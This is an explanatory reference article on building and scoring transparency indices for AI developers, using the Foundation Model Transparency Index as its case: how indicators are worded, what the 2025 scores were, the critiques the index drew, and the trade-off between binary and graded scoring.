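# Designing and Scoring Transparency Indices for Foundation Model Developers: Indicators, Weights and Reliability

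## What a transparency index measures and how one is built

A transparency index for AI developers measures how much each company tells the public about the models it builds. Researchers write a list of questions about disclosure, check each company's documents against it, and add up the results into one score per company. These companies build foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from huge quantities of text, images or other data and that people can adapt to many tasks. One example is OpenAI's GPT-4, whose early uses included a tutoring program at Khan Academy, fraud detection at the payments company Stripe and a project to preserve the Icelandic language (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

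Building a foundation model takes huge amounts of data and computation, while adapting one can be as simple as typing instructions into a text box. As a result, a handful of companies build the leading models, and thousands of firms and millions of consumers depend on them. Those users know little about what went into the models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation used for training (the "compute") and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety.

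The missing facts have practical uses. Writers and publishers who sue over copyright want to know which works a developer trained on. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks. A published test result is hard to interpret if the developer may have trained the model on the test questions, and outsiders cannot rule that out unless the developer measures and reports the overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the thirteen companies it scored had adequately measured and reported this overlap.

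Bommasani and colleagues also argue from precedent. Social media companies disclosed little about how they moderated posts and shared user data, and the public learned late of harms such as the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Outside measurement has helped before. Some intrusive tracking practices stopped after researchers at Princeton studied how websites track their visitors.

In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company wanted to be extremely transparent, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the public deserved to know what was going on. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes both and remarks that such promises are easy to put off. Ritchie proposes asking for one specific figure that the companies already have, the compute used to train each model. An index extends this approach to a hundred items, which are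 the same for every company.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators, customers and researchers need information from developers before they can act on anything else. They concede that publishing a bad practice does not end it, that a company can use a show of openness to fend off regulation, and that disclosure can conflict with privacy and trade secrets. Lawmakers have partly accepted the argument for disclosure. California and the European Union have both passed laws that require some transparency about the risks of the most advanced models, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes. An index can show lawmakers which facts companies withhold when disclosure is voluntary.

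### What a composite index is

Transparency cannot be measured directly, and it can vary by subject within one company, which may describe its usage rules at length but say nothing about its data. Social scientists measure such concepts with a composite index, which combines many small measurements into one figure. A well-known example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by living standards.

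The standard guide to building one is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote together with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. It defines a composite indicator as individual indicators compiled into a single index on the basis of an underlying model, where "model" means a theory of what the concept consists of. In the simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

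score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a company's result on one indicator, and each w is that indicator's weight. If every x is 0 or 1 and every weight is one point, the score is the number of indicators on which the company disclosed enough.

Statisticians disagree about whether to combine the indicators into a single score. Supporters hold that a single figure captures something real and draws attention from journalists and policymakers that a table of a hundred rows will not. Opponents would publish only the table, because they regard the choice of weights as arbitrary. The OECD does not settle the dispute, but it warns that strength in one area of a composite can hide serious failings in another. It also compares building a composite to building a computational model, where the result depends more on the builder's craft than on any universal rule.

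### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academic researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), according to the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The page lists a five-member advisory board that includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The team publishes its members' ties to the industry. One member, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025; the 2025 paper states that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

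The team has published three editions.

| Edition | Published | Companies scored | Who compiled the evidence | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | December 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies; the team for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

The means are not directly comparable across editions because the team rewrote most of the indicators for 2025 and the set of companies changed. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. No later edition appeared on the official page at the end of July 2026 or in a news search in early December 2026.

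Every edition has had 100 indicators in three domains. In the 2025 edition, the upstream domain has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, including where the data came from, how much compute the training took, and what the developer paid the people who wrote or labelled examples. The model domain has 30, on the model's architecture, its abilities and risks, and how the company released it. Several concern post-training, the stages after the first large training run that shape how a model behaves. The downstream domain has 36, on who uses the model, under what rules, and how the company deals with misuse.

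The team scores each company on one flagship model because companies do not treat all their models alike. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4 closed but released the weights of Whisper, its speech recognition model, along with many details of how it works. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In 2025, the seven companies that submitted reports each chose their flagship in consultation with the team, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. A company's score therefore describes how it treated one model, and the score might have been different if another had been chosen.

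The index measures disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a developer behaves well. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with wages. A developer that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour earns the point for the wages indicator, while a developer that pays $20 an hour but does not disclose it earns nothing. Under the 2023 rules, a company could generally also earn a point by stating that it does not do something, for instance that it has no channel for user feedback. The scorers rely on developers' own statements, so the total does not show whether those statements are true.

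Disclosure is also different from releasing a model openly. Publishing the weights satisfies only one of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that publish their weights, scored 32 and 26 in 2025, while Writer, an American company that sells to businesses and keeps its weights closed, scored 72.

### The 2025 scores

| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Report prepared by | Score out of 100 |
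|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
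| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Team | 14 |

Wan and colleagues list Anthropic's score as 43 and Meta's as 28 in a passage on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but as 46 and 31 elsewhere in the same paper. Only the second pair fits their stated mean. The thirteen totals add up to 529 with 46 and 31, for an average of 40.69, but would average 40.23 with 43 and 28 (calculated for this reference from the published totals). Stanford HAI also gives Meta's score as 31. Some of the team's summaries round the mean to 40 and others to 41.

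The table describes disclosure about models that were flagships in the spring of 2025, and it leaves out a good part of the industry. The team contacted 23 developers. Ten of them, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply, and the team left them unscored rather than giving them zeros. A company can therefore avoid a low rank by not taking part, unless the team thinks it important enough to score anyway, as it did with xAI and five others.

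Companies with similar totals can disclose different information, so anyone who wants to know how open a company is about a particular subject has to look at its scores for that subject. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32. DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for compute and three of the four for basic information about the model, while OpenAI earned none in either category. On monitoring after release, OpenAI earned five of the seven points and DeepSeek none. Wan and colleagues report that the two companies received the same score on only 53 of the 100 indicators, which means that they earned just ten points on the same indicators (a calculation made for this reference).

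### The decisions behind a total

The OECD sets out ten steps for building a composite indicator, from defining the concept to presenting the results. A transparency index can skip some of them. It doesn't need to estimate missing data, for example, because missing information is what it measures and scores as zero. It also needs added steps for collecting and checking judgements. Country comparisons often start from figures that a statistical office has already compiled, but for a transparency index someone must read a company's documents and judge whether they answer the question.

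Training compute, the figure Ritchie asks for, illustrates how an index is built. Researchers first turn the subject into indicators. "Compute" might mean only the final training run, or it could include all the earlier experiments, and the 2025 edition has a separate indicator for each. Then they choose a scoring scale. The FMTI scores each indicator 0 or 1, so they must decide how exact a figure has to be to earn the point. In 2023 several developers published enough for an outsider to estimate their compute, but none stated it precisely enough, and all ten scored zero. A graded score with a middle level would have separated the developers who gave partial information from those who gave none.

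The next decision is what evidence to count. In 2023 the team used only what companies had already made public. Since 2024 it has invited companies to submit reports, in which they can disclose figures for the first time, so the score now depends partly on whether a company takes part. Two researchers score each answer separately and compare results, which shows how much the written rule leaves to opinion. The company then sees its draft scores in a response round and can point to a document that the scorers missed or, in recent editions, publish something new.

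An index has weights even if nobody sets them. Each FMTI indicator is worth one point, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators the team writes about it. Compute had seven indicators in 2023 and has nine in 2025.

Finally, the OECD recommends a sensitivity analysis to check whether the ranking would hold under other reasonable choices. This means recomputing the scores with different weights, or with an indicator left out, and seeing which positions change. Google and Amazon are an obvious pair to test because Google leads by only 41 to 39. Google disclosed enough to score on ten indicators where Amazon did not, and Amazon did so on eight where Google did not. If three of Google's ten had been left out of the index, Amazon would rank higher.

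## Choosing and wording indicators for data, compute, architecture and post-training

The FMTI team kept only 9 of its 100 indicators unchanged for the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues count 55 new indicators, and the team made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones. The team had already used the 2023 list for two editions, and critics had publicly attacked it, so the revision is a useful record of which kinds of question had failed.

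Wan and colleagues give several reasons for the changes. Companies could earn points on some old indicators with statements too vague to be useful, so the team made those indicators stricter. It had never settled what makes a test result reproducible, so for 2025 it required the code and the prompts. It asked for less on topics where companies had disclosed nothing. It added subjects that had grown since 2023, such as synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model generates. It also asked more about the companies themselves, including the organization chart of the people who build the model.

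### Turning a topic into a rule

Bommasani and colleagues drew their topics from earlier proposals for documenting datasets and models and from studies of the low-paid workers who label data. A copy of the 2023 list in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources* pairs the indicator on data curation with two papers. One of them, *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposes a standard information sheet for every dataset. Bommasani and colleagues wanted each indicator to be "concrete, specific, and decidable", so that a scorer with the documents could answer yes or no.

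A list built this way becomes outdated quickly. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published the 2023 list in a peer-reviewed journal in February 2025, as *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team was already writing its replacement, which took from January to March.

Each indicator in the 2025 edition has a name, a short question, scoring notes, and an invented example of an answer that would earn the point. The notes do the most to define what earns the point. Under the 2024 notes, a company had to report the size of its training data in suitable units, to one significant figure, with separate figures for text, images and other types of data. IBM earned the point by answering "2.5 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024). For 2025 the team added that the figure should cover only data used in training. Without that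 sentence, a company that collected 20 trillion tokens and trained on 12 trillion could have reported either number.

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows IBM's 2025 answers beside the notes and the scorers' reasons. Because IBM scored 95, the report is a good place to see how little an answer can contain and still pass.

The example answers were new in 2025. Wan and colleagues credit them with making disclosures more uniform across companies and observe that almost every IBM answer copies the example's format. Uniform answers are easier to score and compare, but companies can also see from an example how short a passing answer can be. Examples also need proofreading. In the one for the division of compute between teams, the shares add up to only 95 percent.

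In March and April 2025 the advisory board and outside researchers reviewed the draft. Wan and colleagues thank three reviewers by name, including Nathan Lambert, who had been lead author on a fierce critique of the 2023 list. The companies being scored also had some influence. The team says that, partly because of its conversations with them, it narrowed some questions and excused companies from supplying facts that only a supplier holds. Both changes are defensible, but they made points easier to earn.

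A designer should also check the draft for overlap, for example by counting how many points a single statement can earn. IBM earned three points by stating that it had acquired no new human-made data, one each for the sources of such data, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay and protections. It earned two more by stating that it does not train on customers' usage. Five of IBM's twelve points for data acquisition therefore rest on two statements (calculated for this reference from the published report).

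Scores can also show where indicators overlap. IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for the final training run, the compute including experiments, the energy use and the water use, while the other eleven companies disclosed none of these. Awarding four points for one pattern needs a justification, although the pattern doesn't prove that any of the four indicators is redundant, since a company could publish its compute and withhold its water use. Wan and colleagues publish correlations between companies, and correlations between indicators would also have been useful.

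### Data

Twenty of the 34 upstream indicators in 2025 are about data. Twelve cover how the developer acquired it, three cover how the developer processed it, and five cover its properties, such as size and language.

The 2023 list asked about data sources in general. For 2025 the team asks only for the top five by volume, and it asks separately for each kind:

| Kind of data | What the team asks for in 2025 |
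|---|---|
| Public datasets | The top five sources |
| Web crawling | The crawler's name and how a website can opt out |
| Usage data from the developer's own products | The top five sources, and how users learn of the practice |
| Licensed data | The top five sources, and the terms of payment |
| New human-made data | The top five sources, the instructions to workers, and their pay, location and protections |
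| Synthetic data | The top five sources, and the main purpose of each |

A company that would never publish an inventory of hundreds of datasets might agree to name five. The limit can leave out important sources, though, because volume is a poor guide to importance. A collection of books can be a small share of the training data and still carry the most legal risk. In 2025, Anthropic settled a copyright suit by authors for $1.5 billion. The team also chose to be lenient about the method for ranking sources.

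The 2025 list leaves out some earlier questions. In 2023 the team asked who had created the data and what its copyright and licence status was, and no company earned a point on these questions. The 2025 list has no direct question about how much of the training data is under copyright. Dropping a question that no company answers makes the list better at distinguishing companies, but it also removes a public record of companies' refusal to disclose. Wan and colleagues say that future editions may look more closely at copyright policy.

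A single word in the notes can affect several points. "New" human-made data means data the developer acquired specifically to build the model, and the notes list the labelling company Scale AI as a possible source. IBM lists "Scale" among the firms that license data to it but says it acquired no new human-made data. Both statements can be true if IBM licensed an existing dataset. The scorers accepted both, and three points depended on that reading.

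Other rules are lenient on purpose. A company can earn the point for labour practices by disclosing that it does not know what they are, and the point for licensing payments by stating that a contract forbids it to reveal them. IBM earned the licensing point without giving any amounts. It wrote that it pays three suppliers "a license fee" and that its contract with a fourth prohibits disclosure.

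The name of an indicator can also suggest more than its rule requires. To earn the point for "data replicability", a developer must list the public data and the data that outsiders can get from third parties, and say where to find both. It need not release datasets that it made itself. IBM's technical paper includes some of these, and they are not public. IBM therefore told outside researchers where to get only part of its training data, although Stanford HAI reports that IBM alone gave enough detail for them to replicate it. Similarly, a developer can earn the point for outside access to the data by naming one financially independent party with access. IBM named its auditor and Red Hat, but IBM owns Red Hat, so only the auditor could meet the test of independence.

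The questions about composition are stricter. A developer must give, to two significant figures, the share of every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the text, and explain how it identified the languages. It must also divide the data into subject areas more specific than "internet data". IBM reported that English made up 80 percent of its non-code documents and that finance and business made up 40 percent of its data. But eight of the thirteen companies earned none of the five points for data properties, and the average score was 15 percent, the lowest of any subject in the index.

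### Compute

The nine compute indicators cover the amount of computation in the final training run, the amount including research and development, duration, hardware, provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and the division of compute between teams. The most important change is the separate indicator for research and development, because developers run many smaller experiments to choose the data and settings.

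IBM's answers illustrate the difference. IBM estimates that the final run of its Granite 3.0 8B model took 5.66 × 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, and that the whole Granite 3.0 family took 5.30 × 10²⁴, including experiments. The 8B model's final run was about 11 percent of that total (calculated for this reference). IBM counted the family together because the models shared most of the experiments.

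The notes require one significant figure and a description of the method, which lets a reader follow the arithmetic. IBM started from 832,102 hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the training:

- Compute: 832,102 GPU-hours × 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ operations
- Energy: 832,102 GPU-hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 1.3 for cooling and other overheads ≈ 757 megawatt-hours
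- Carbon: 757,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.39 kilograms ≈ 295 tonnes
- Water: 757,000 kilowatt-hours × 2.83 litres ≈ 2.1 million litres

So one measured number, multiplied by a few constants, produced four answers and four points. A company willing to publish its GPU-hours can calculate most of the other figures from them. This supports having fewer indicators here, but the local electricity supply and cooling system can change the carbon and water figures a great deal, which is an argument for keeping the indicators separate.

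A required method also makes errors easier to spot if someone checks the figures. IBM reported that it trained the model on 768 processors over 120 days. Running all of them throughout would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than two and a half times the 832,102 IBM reported for the same run (calculated for this reference). There may be an innocent explanation, such as long pauses or periods when only some of the processors were in use. The scorers awarded both points without commenting on the gap. The notes could ask companies to reconcile the two figures.

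These answers are also about Granite 3.0, although IBM's flagship in the index was Granite 3.3. IBM explains that this kind of version update can involve more training. A designer should therefore require companies to name the exact version in every answer, or explicitly allow answers about an older version and ask for the additional compute used in later training.

The carbon indicator also needs to define how emissions are calculated. Meta reported 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4 using the location-based method, which counts emissions from the local electricity supply, and zero using the market-based method, which accounts for the clean energy Meta buys. Under the notes, a developer should state its method but can use either. A company that reported only the market-based figure could therefore describe a very large training run as free of emissions.

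The notes for the hardware indicator require both the type and the number of chips. Meta gave the type and the total hours for Llama 4 but not the number of chips, so its partial answer does not meet this strict rule. Whether such an answer should earn half a point is a question about the scoring scale.

Many companies rent their computers and cannot measure the electricity use themselves. Since 2025, such a company can earn the energy, carbon or water point by stating what information it lacks and why. AI21 Labs rents its hardware, but its answer about water use and other environmental effects referred instead to its providers' sustainability and carbon-offset programs. Wan and colleagues list it among the ten companies that disclosed none of the key environmental information.

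The easiest question was who supplied the computers, and nine of the thirteen companies answered it. Google refused to give the amount of compute, saying that the figure, combined with the number of parameters and other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods.

### Architecture

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including how the parts fit together and how data moves through them. In 2023 a company could earn a separate point for each simple fact of this kind. The 2025 team merged five of these facts into one indicator, so a company must disclose the model's input type, output type, size, components and architecture to earn a single point.

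After the merger, developers can no longer earn a point by disclosing only trivial facts, such as that a chatbot accepts and produces text, which any user can see. One missing fact now loses the point, and many companies keep model size secret. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the four points for model information. The merger also reduced how much these facts count in the total, so it changed the weights as well as the wording.

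The five facts require different levels of detail. Under the notes, any clear description of the architecture is acceptable, even an incomplete one. "Decoder-only transformer", the standard design for language models, is nearly enough. The size is the number of weights, or parameters, to one significant figure, such as 70 billion.

A second indicator, "deeper model properties", requires enough detail for an outsider to build the same network. Publishing the configuration file satisfies it, because standard software can construct the network from that file, though without the trained weights. Five companies met this requirement. A buyer can estimate running costs from the basic facts covered by the first indicator, but a researcher needs the configuration file.

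The third covers which other models the developer started from, and how. This includes fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, as well as merging and distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. IBM answered that it trained its model from scratch and that the model does not depend on any other. But IBM also reported, in its answers about synthetic data, that it generated training data with several models, including Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi. Many researchers would call training on another model's output a form of distillation. IBM disclosed the practice, though under a different heading, and the same facts support either answer to the dependency question. A sentence in the notes on whether such training counts as distillation would settle it.

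The fourth indicator covers the time and compute the model needs to do a specified task on specified hardware. Only IBM and Writer earned it. Outsiders have no official figure for estimating what the other companies' models cost to run.

### Post-training

In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the ones that receive a high reward more likely. There are fewer established units for describing these stages than for describing compute.

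The 2025 list begins by requiring developers to name every stage that substantially changes the model, and then to state the purpose of each. IBM described two phases of pre-training, one of supervised fine-tuning and one of reinforcement learning. Under the scoring notes, a developer can answer the second question with a statement of intent (such as making the model less harmful), a mathematical objective, or test results from before and after the stage. Each earns the same point, although a statement of intent is easy for a company to give and test results could reveal a good deal. Even so, only about half of the companies answered these questions, fewer than in earlier editions.

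The capability indicator shows how to repair a vague question. In 2023, developers earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". A phrase as broad as "text generation" could count towards the point, though every language model generates text. A designer can fix such a question by first considering how a reader would use the answer. A business choosing a model wants to know which tasks the developer worked on, because the developer had reason to test the model and correct its failures on those tasks. The developer certainly knows the answer, because it chose what to work on. The 2025 team therefore asked which capabilities the developer had specifically optimized for during post-training.

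The last column of the table is a draft, written for this reference, that takes the repair one step further. Its sample answer is invented.

| | 2023 | 2025 | A stricter draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must describe | The model's capabilities | The capabilities it optimized for in post-training | Each capability it optimized for, and how |
| What earns the point | A clear description of several, even if incomplete | A list, including any that the final model lacks | For each, the kind of data or reward, and one test score from before and after |
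| An answer that could pass | "Text generation" and another general ability | "Instruction following, reasoning, code, math, safety" | "Code: rewarded programs that passed automatic tests; score rose from 41 to 63 percent" |

The answer in the 2025 column is IBM's own. It is better than "text generation", but most developers of language models could give the same one. The stricter draft would show where IBM differs from its competitors. It would also bring in reinforcement learning, since none of the 100 indicators specifically covers what a developer rewarded. But fewer companies would answer, scorers would have more to check, and a company would lose the whole point over one missing score. Seven of the thirteen companies passed the 2025 version, so it already separates those that say what they worked on from those that only advertise what the model can do.

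The stricter rule on reproducing test results requires a company to provide open-source code and the prompts an outsider needs to repeat all of its reported tests. Twelve companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM met this standard. IBM could meet it by pointing to a public testing toolkit because all its tests were public. Only IBM met the standard for risk tests.

The 2025 list has four indicators on mitigations, the steps that a developer takes to reduce the model's risks. Eight companies passed the indicator on what the mitigations are, five passed on which risk each one addresses, three on whether they work, and none on whether an outsider can repeat the test.

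IBM is one of the three, and its answer shows a fault in the wording. To earn the point for effectiveness, a company must publish its risk results from before and after the mitigations, or report that it "does not mitigate risk in this way". IBM wrote that it does not measure risk beforehand because the model cannot yet follow instructions at that stage and the usual tests don't suit it. The scorers treated this as an exemption and awarded the point. IBM gave the same answer to the question about repeating the test but received zero, because that question exempts only companies that do not mitigate risk at all. Wan and colleagues count IBM among the companies that disclose evaluations of how well their mitigations work, but IBM's report contains no such evaluation.

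The team could fix this by recording "not measured" as a separate answer. Readers could then distinguish a company that tested its mitigations from one that explained why it had not. The team would still have to decide whether a good explanation deserves a point.

### The EleutherAI critique

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They published the critique in October, the same month as the index's first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models. They disclosed that they had a stake in the dispute because they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had.

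BLOOMZ was a research model that anyone could download. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for it, such as how many people the model affects or how a banned user can appeal. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on other people's computers, and open-source developers would consider it a breach of trust to try. The critics rescored BLOOMZ at 85 percent, while the highest published score that year was 54 percent.

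The index team replied to its critics that a developer could earn points by disclosing that it does not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything they might later be asked about. They have a point, and the 2025 list still awards points for denials, including five to IBM for two of them. But companies now receive the questions and can fill in the denials, so the problem mostly affects those that do not submit a report. The 2025 edition also leaves out non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ. This narrows what the index claims to cover and leaves the hardest cases unresolved.

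Critics also disputed what the index counted as transparency. Machine learning researchers usually mean the release of the data, the model and the evaluation procedures. By EleutherAI's count, releasing the weights and the data was worth 3 points out of 100. The index team answered that open weights also helped a developer on five other indicators, such as the change log. The critics correctly replied that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned all five. The 2025 list gives one point each for open weights, outside access to the data and replicability, which is again 3 out of 100 (counted for this reference). Releasing the training code earns another point. Whether that is too little depends on how much weight a reader gives to open research.

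The critics also saw that a pair of yes-or-no questions can act as hidden levels of a single question. In 2023 a company could earn one point for letting outsiders query its data and another for giving them direct access. Similarly, it could earn one point for testing for unintended harm and another if the test was reproducible. Such pairs give a subject extra weight without anyone having argued for it. For 2025 the team replaced the two data-access questions with one and combined the separate groups on risks, limitations and trustworthiness. It kept the paired questions about tests and their reproducibility, and the questions about mitigations form a longer sequence of the same kind.

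The revision addresses other objections more fully. In 2023, GPT-4 received half the points for methods and basic model facts, though the critics found nothing substantial in OpenAI's disclosures about how it built the model. In 2025, after the team merged the indicators for basic facts, OpenAI earned no points for model information. The critics had also objected that developers who rent cloud computers may be unable to report energy use, and the new exemption covers such cases. But the team kept a question about ways to detect machine-generated content, which the critics had called a mistake because no reliable method existed for text.

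Their broadest prediction was that the index would become "pay-to-win", with large companies hiring people to write a paragraph for every indicator and small ones falling behind. The 2025 results do not fit the prediction about size, because Writer and AI21 Labs finished second and third, far ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta, which could easily afford the staff. The worry that companies would write to the checklist has more support, because IBM followed the sample answers closely. But IBM also published compute, energy and cost figures that most of its competitors withhold, and these are useful regardless of their format.

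### Whether companies can answer the questions

A company may leave an answer blank because it does not know, because a contract forbids disclosure, or because it prefers to keep the fact secret. The index designer needs to know which, because a question that no company can answer should be removed, while one that companies refuse to answer may still be a valid measure of transparency.

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so at least one company can answer every one of those questions. This is weaker evidence that developers of the largest models could do the same, because IBM's compute and cost answers describe a model with 8 billion parameters that cost about $10 million, and developers of the largest models have more to lose by revealing their methods. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models with the highest estimated compute were also the most secretive about it.

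Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators is proprietary. Google sometimes gave specific reasons. It said that details of the training data could help someone poison the data with harmful material, and that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects. A better definition in the notes could address the lack of a standard method, but rewording the indicator will not remove the concern about poisoning.

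European law may partly determine how data indicators are chosen and worded. The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. This applies even to developers who haven't signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the index, helped to write. The EU's AI Office has produced a template for the summaries, and the FMTI team matched its 2025 data indicators to the template's categories. The obligations took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the obligations to raise companies' scores from the 2026 edition onward.

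Before sending companies the next questionnaire, a designer can score a few of these published summaries against the scoring notes to see where they differ. If a company names its main licensed sources in a European summary after leaving that answer blank for the index, it had the information and chose not to give it. A summary may also satisfy the regulator but lack the detail the notes require, even when the categories match. The FMTI, for example, asks for the five largest sources of each kind and for language shares to two significant figures.

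## Deciding between binary and graded scores

After wording an indicator, the designer chooses between a binary score (0 or 1) and a graded score with levels in between. The FMTI team has used binary scores in all three editions, although four of its members had used a five-level scale in another study four months before the first edition.

### The case for 0 or 1

Bommasani and colleagues argue that binary scoring makes each decision simpler, leaves less room for opinion and reduces the overlap between indicators.

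On a binary scale, a scorer only has to decide whether a disclosure meets one threshold. A three-level scale has two thresholds, and a five-level scale has four. Two people each scored 1,300 company-indicator pairs for the 2025 edition, so slightly reducing the work for each decision adds up.

A binary score leaves less room for opinion than a graded one only if the rule clearly defines what earns the point, and many of the rules Bommasani and colleagues used in 2023 did not. A developer could earn the point for the location of its data workers with a "reasonable best-effort description", and another for any "meaningful, though potentially incomplete, discussion" of wider environmental effects. The 2025 rules asked instead for every country with at least 25 percent of the workers, and for a figure for water use. All four rules are binary, but the later two leave a scorer much less to judge.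 Scorers agreed on 85 to 89 percent of indicator-developer pairs, depending on the edition. These rates can't show whether binary scoring helped, because Bommasani and colleagues don't compare it with a graded scale.

A graded scale probably produces more disagreements between scorers than a binary one, but each disagreement changes the total less, so the total can still be more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that scorers effectively toss a coin whenever a disclosure falls on the boundary between two scores. On a binary scale, ten such disclosures give a company's total a typical error of about 1.6 points (0.5 × √10). A three-level scale has twice as many boundaries, so suppose it produces twenty such cases. Each now moves the total by only half a point, and the typical error falls to about 1.1 points (0.25 × √20).

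According to the argument about overlap, an indicator that covers a single fact is less likely to repeat part of another. But to write such indicators, the team has to split broad subjects into several questions, and the answers can depend on each other. Three of the 2025 indicators cover which methods a developer used to process its data, what each method was for, and how the developer carried it out. A company that doesn't name its methods loses all three points, as Meta did. Together the three indicators form a scale from 0 to 3 on one subject, much like the paired questions that the EleutherAI critics objected to. So the FMTI already grades some subjects, though not explicitly.

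### What a binary score leaves out

Bommasani and colleagues concede that, under binary scoring, companies disclosing very different amounts can all earn the same point, and a company with a partial answer can score the same as one that disclosed nothing.

AI21 Labs's disclosures are an example of the first loss. In 2024 the company reported training its model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips. In 2025, as Wan and colleagues note, it reported about 1,500 processors of three types, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. Readers can no longer tell how many of the Nvidia chips were A100s and how many were newer H100s, but AI21's score for the indicator did not change.

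Binary scoring loses the most detail on indicators where companies often have part of the information. For example, a company could score zero on the overlap between training data and test questions whether it measured the overlap for most of its tests or never tried to.

### The rules a binary scale needs

A designer who chooses binary scores has to decide how complete an answer must be. The FMTI's 2025 rules differ a good deal on this:

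| What the answer must cover | Example from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| One case | One independent organization with access to the training data |
| Several cases, even if the list is incomplete | Test results for the model's capabilities |
| The five largest cases | Sources of licensed data |
| Every case | Overlap between the training data and each capability test |
| Every part of the answer | Both the type and the number of chips |

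A binary indicator is much harder to satisfy when it requires every case or every part. A developer that reports twenty capability tests has to measure how much each one overlaps with its training data, while a developer that reports two has to do so only twice, so the point is harder to earn for companies that publish more results. The indicator on data workers requires their pay, location and protections for up to five sources, so a company might have to supply fifteen facts for one point.

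The required precision is also part of the threshold. Many of the FMTI's numerical indicators require one significant figure, which allows a larger percentage error for some values than for others. A reported 9 means a value between 8.5 and 9.5, but a reported 1 can mean anything from 0.95 to 1.5. Allowing a fixed percentage error, such as 20 percent, would treat companies more equally.

Changing the thresholds between editions can change the scores even if companies disclose the same things. For this reason, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the indicators and thresholds of the first edition.

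Some answers will still seem to deserve half a point. In 2023 the team usually rounded these up. It also read documents generously in unclear cases, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that some scores may be higher than the documents justify. Rounding up is reasonable, but another scorer could not follow a rule that only "usually" applies. A company with twelve half-answers would score twelve points higher if scorers rounded up than if they rounded down.

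Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which sets out Meta's 2025 answers and scores, shows that the scorers applied requirements unevenly. The notes for data size require separate figures for each type of data. Meta earned the point even though it gave only totals of about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens for its two Llama 4 models and described the data simply as "multimodal". Its answer about hardware omitted the number of chips, which was also required, and correctly earned no point.

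### Credit for saying no

A company can answer a question without providing what was requested, by saying that it doesn't do the thing in question, that it won't disclose the information, or that it doesn't know. Some of these replies are much more useful to a reader than others.

The FMTI's points for denials are defensible, because a denial is a fact about a company's practices, but the scoring notes need careful wording. Under the 2023 notes on privacy, a developer could earn the point by reporting that it took no steps to deal with personal information in its data. Under the matching note on copyright, a developer could earn the point by reporting that it did take steps, apparently because someone left out the word "not". Taken literally, that meant a developer could earn the point with a bare assurance. The error did no harm, since no company earned the point that year.

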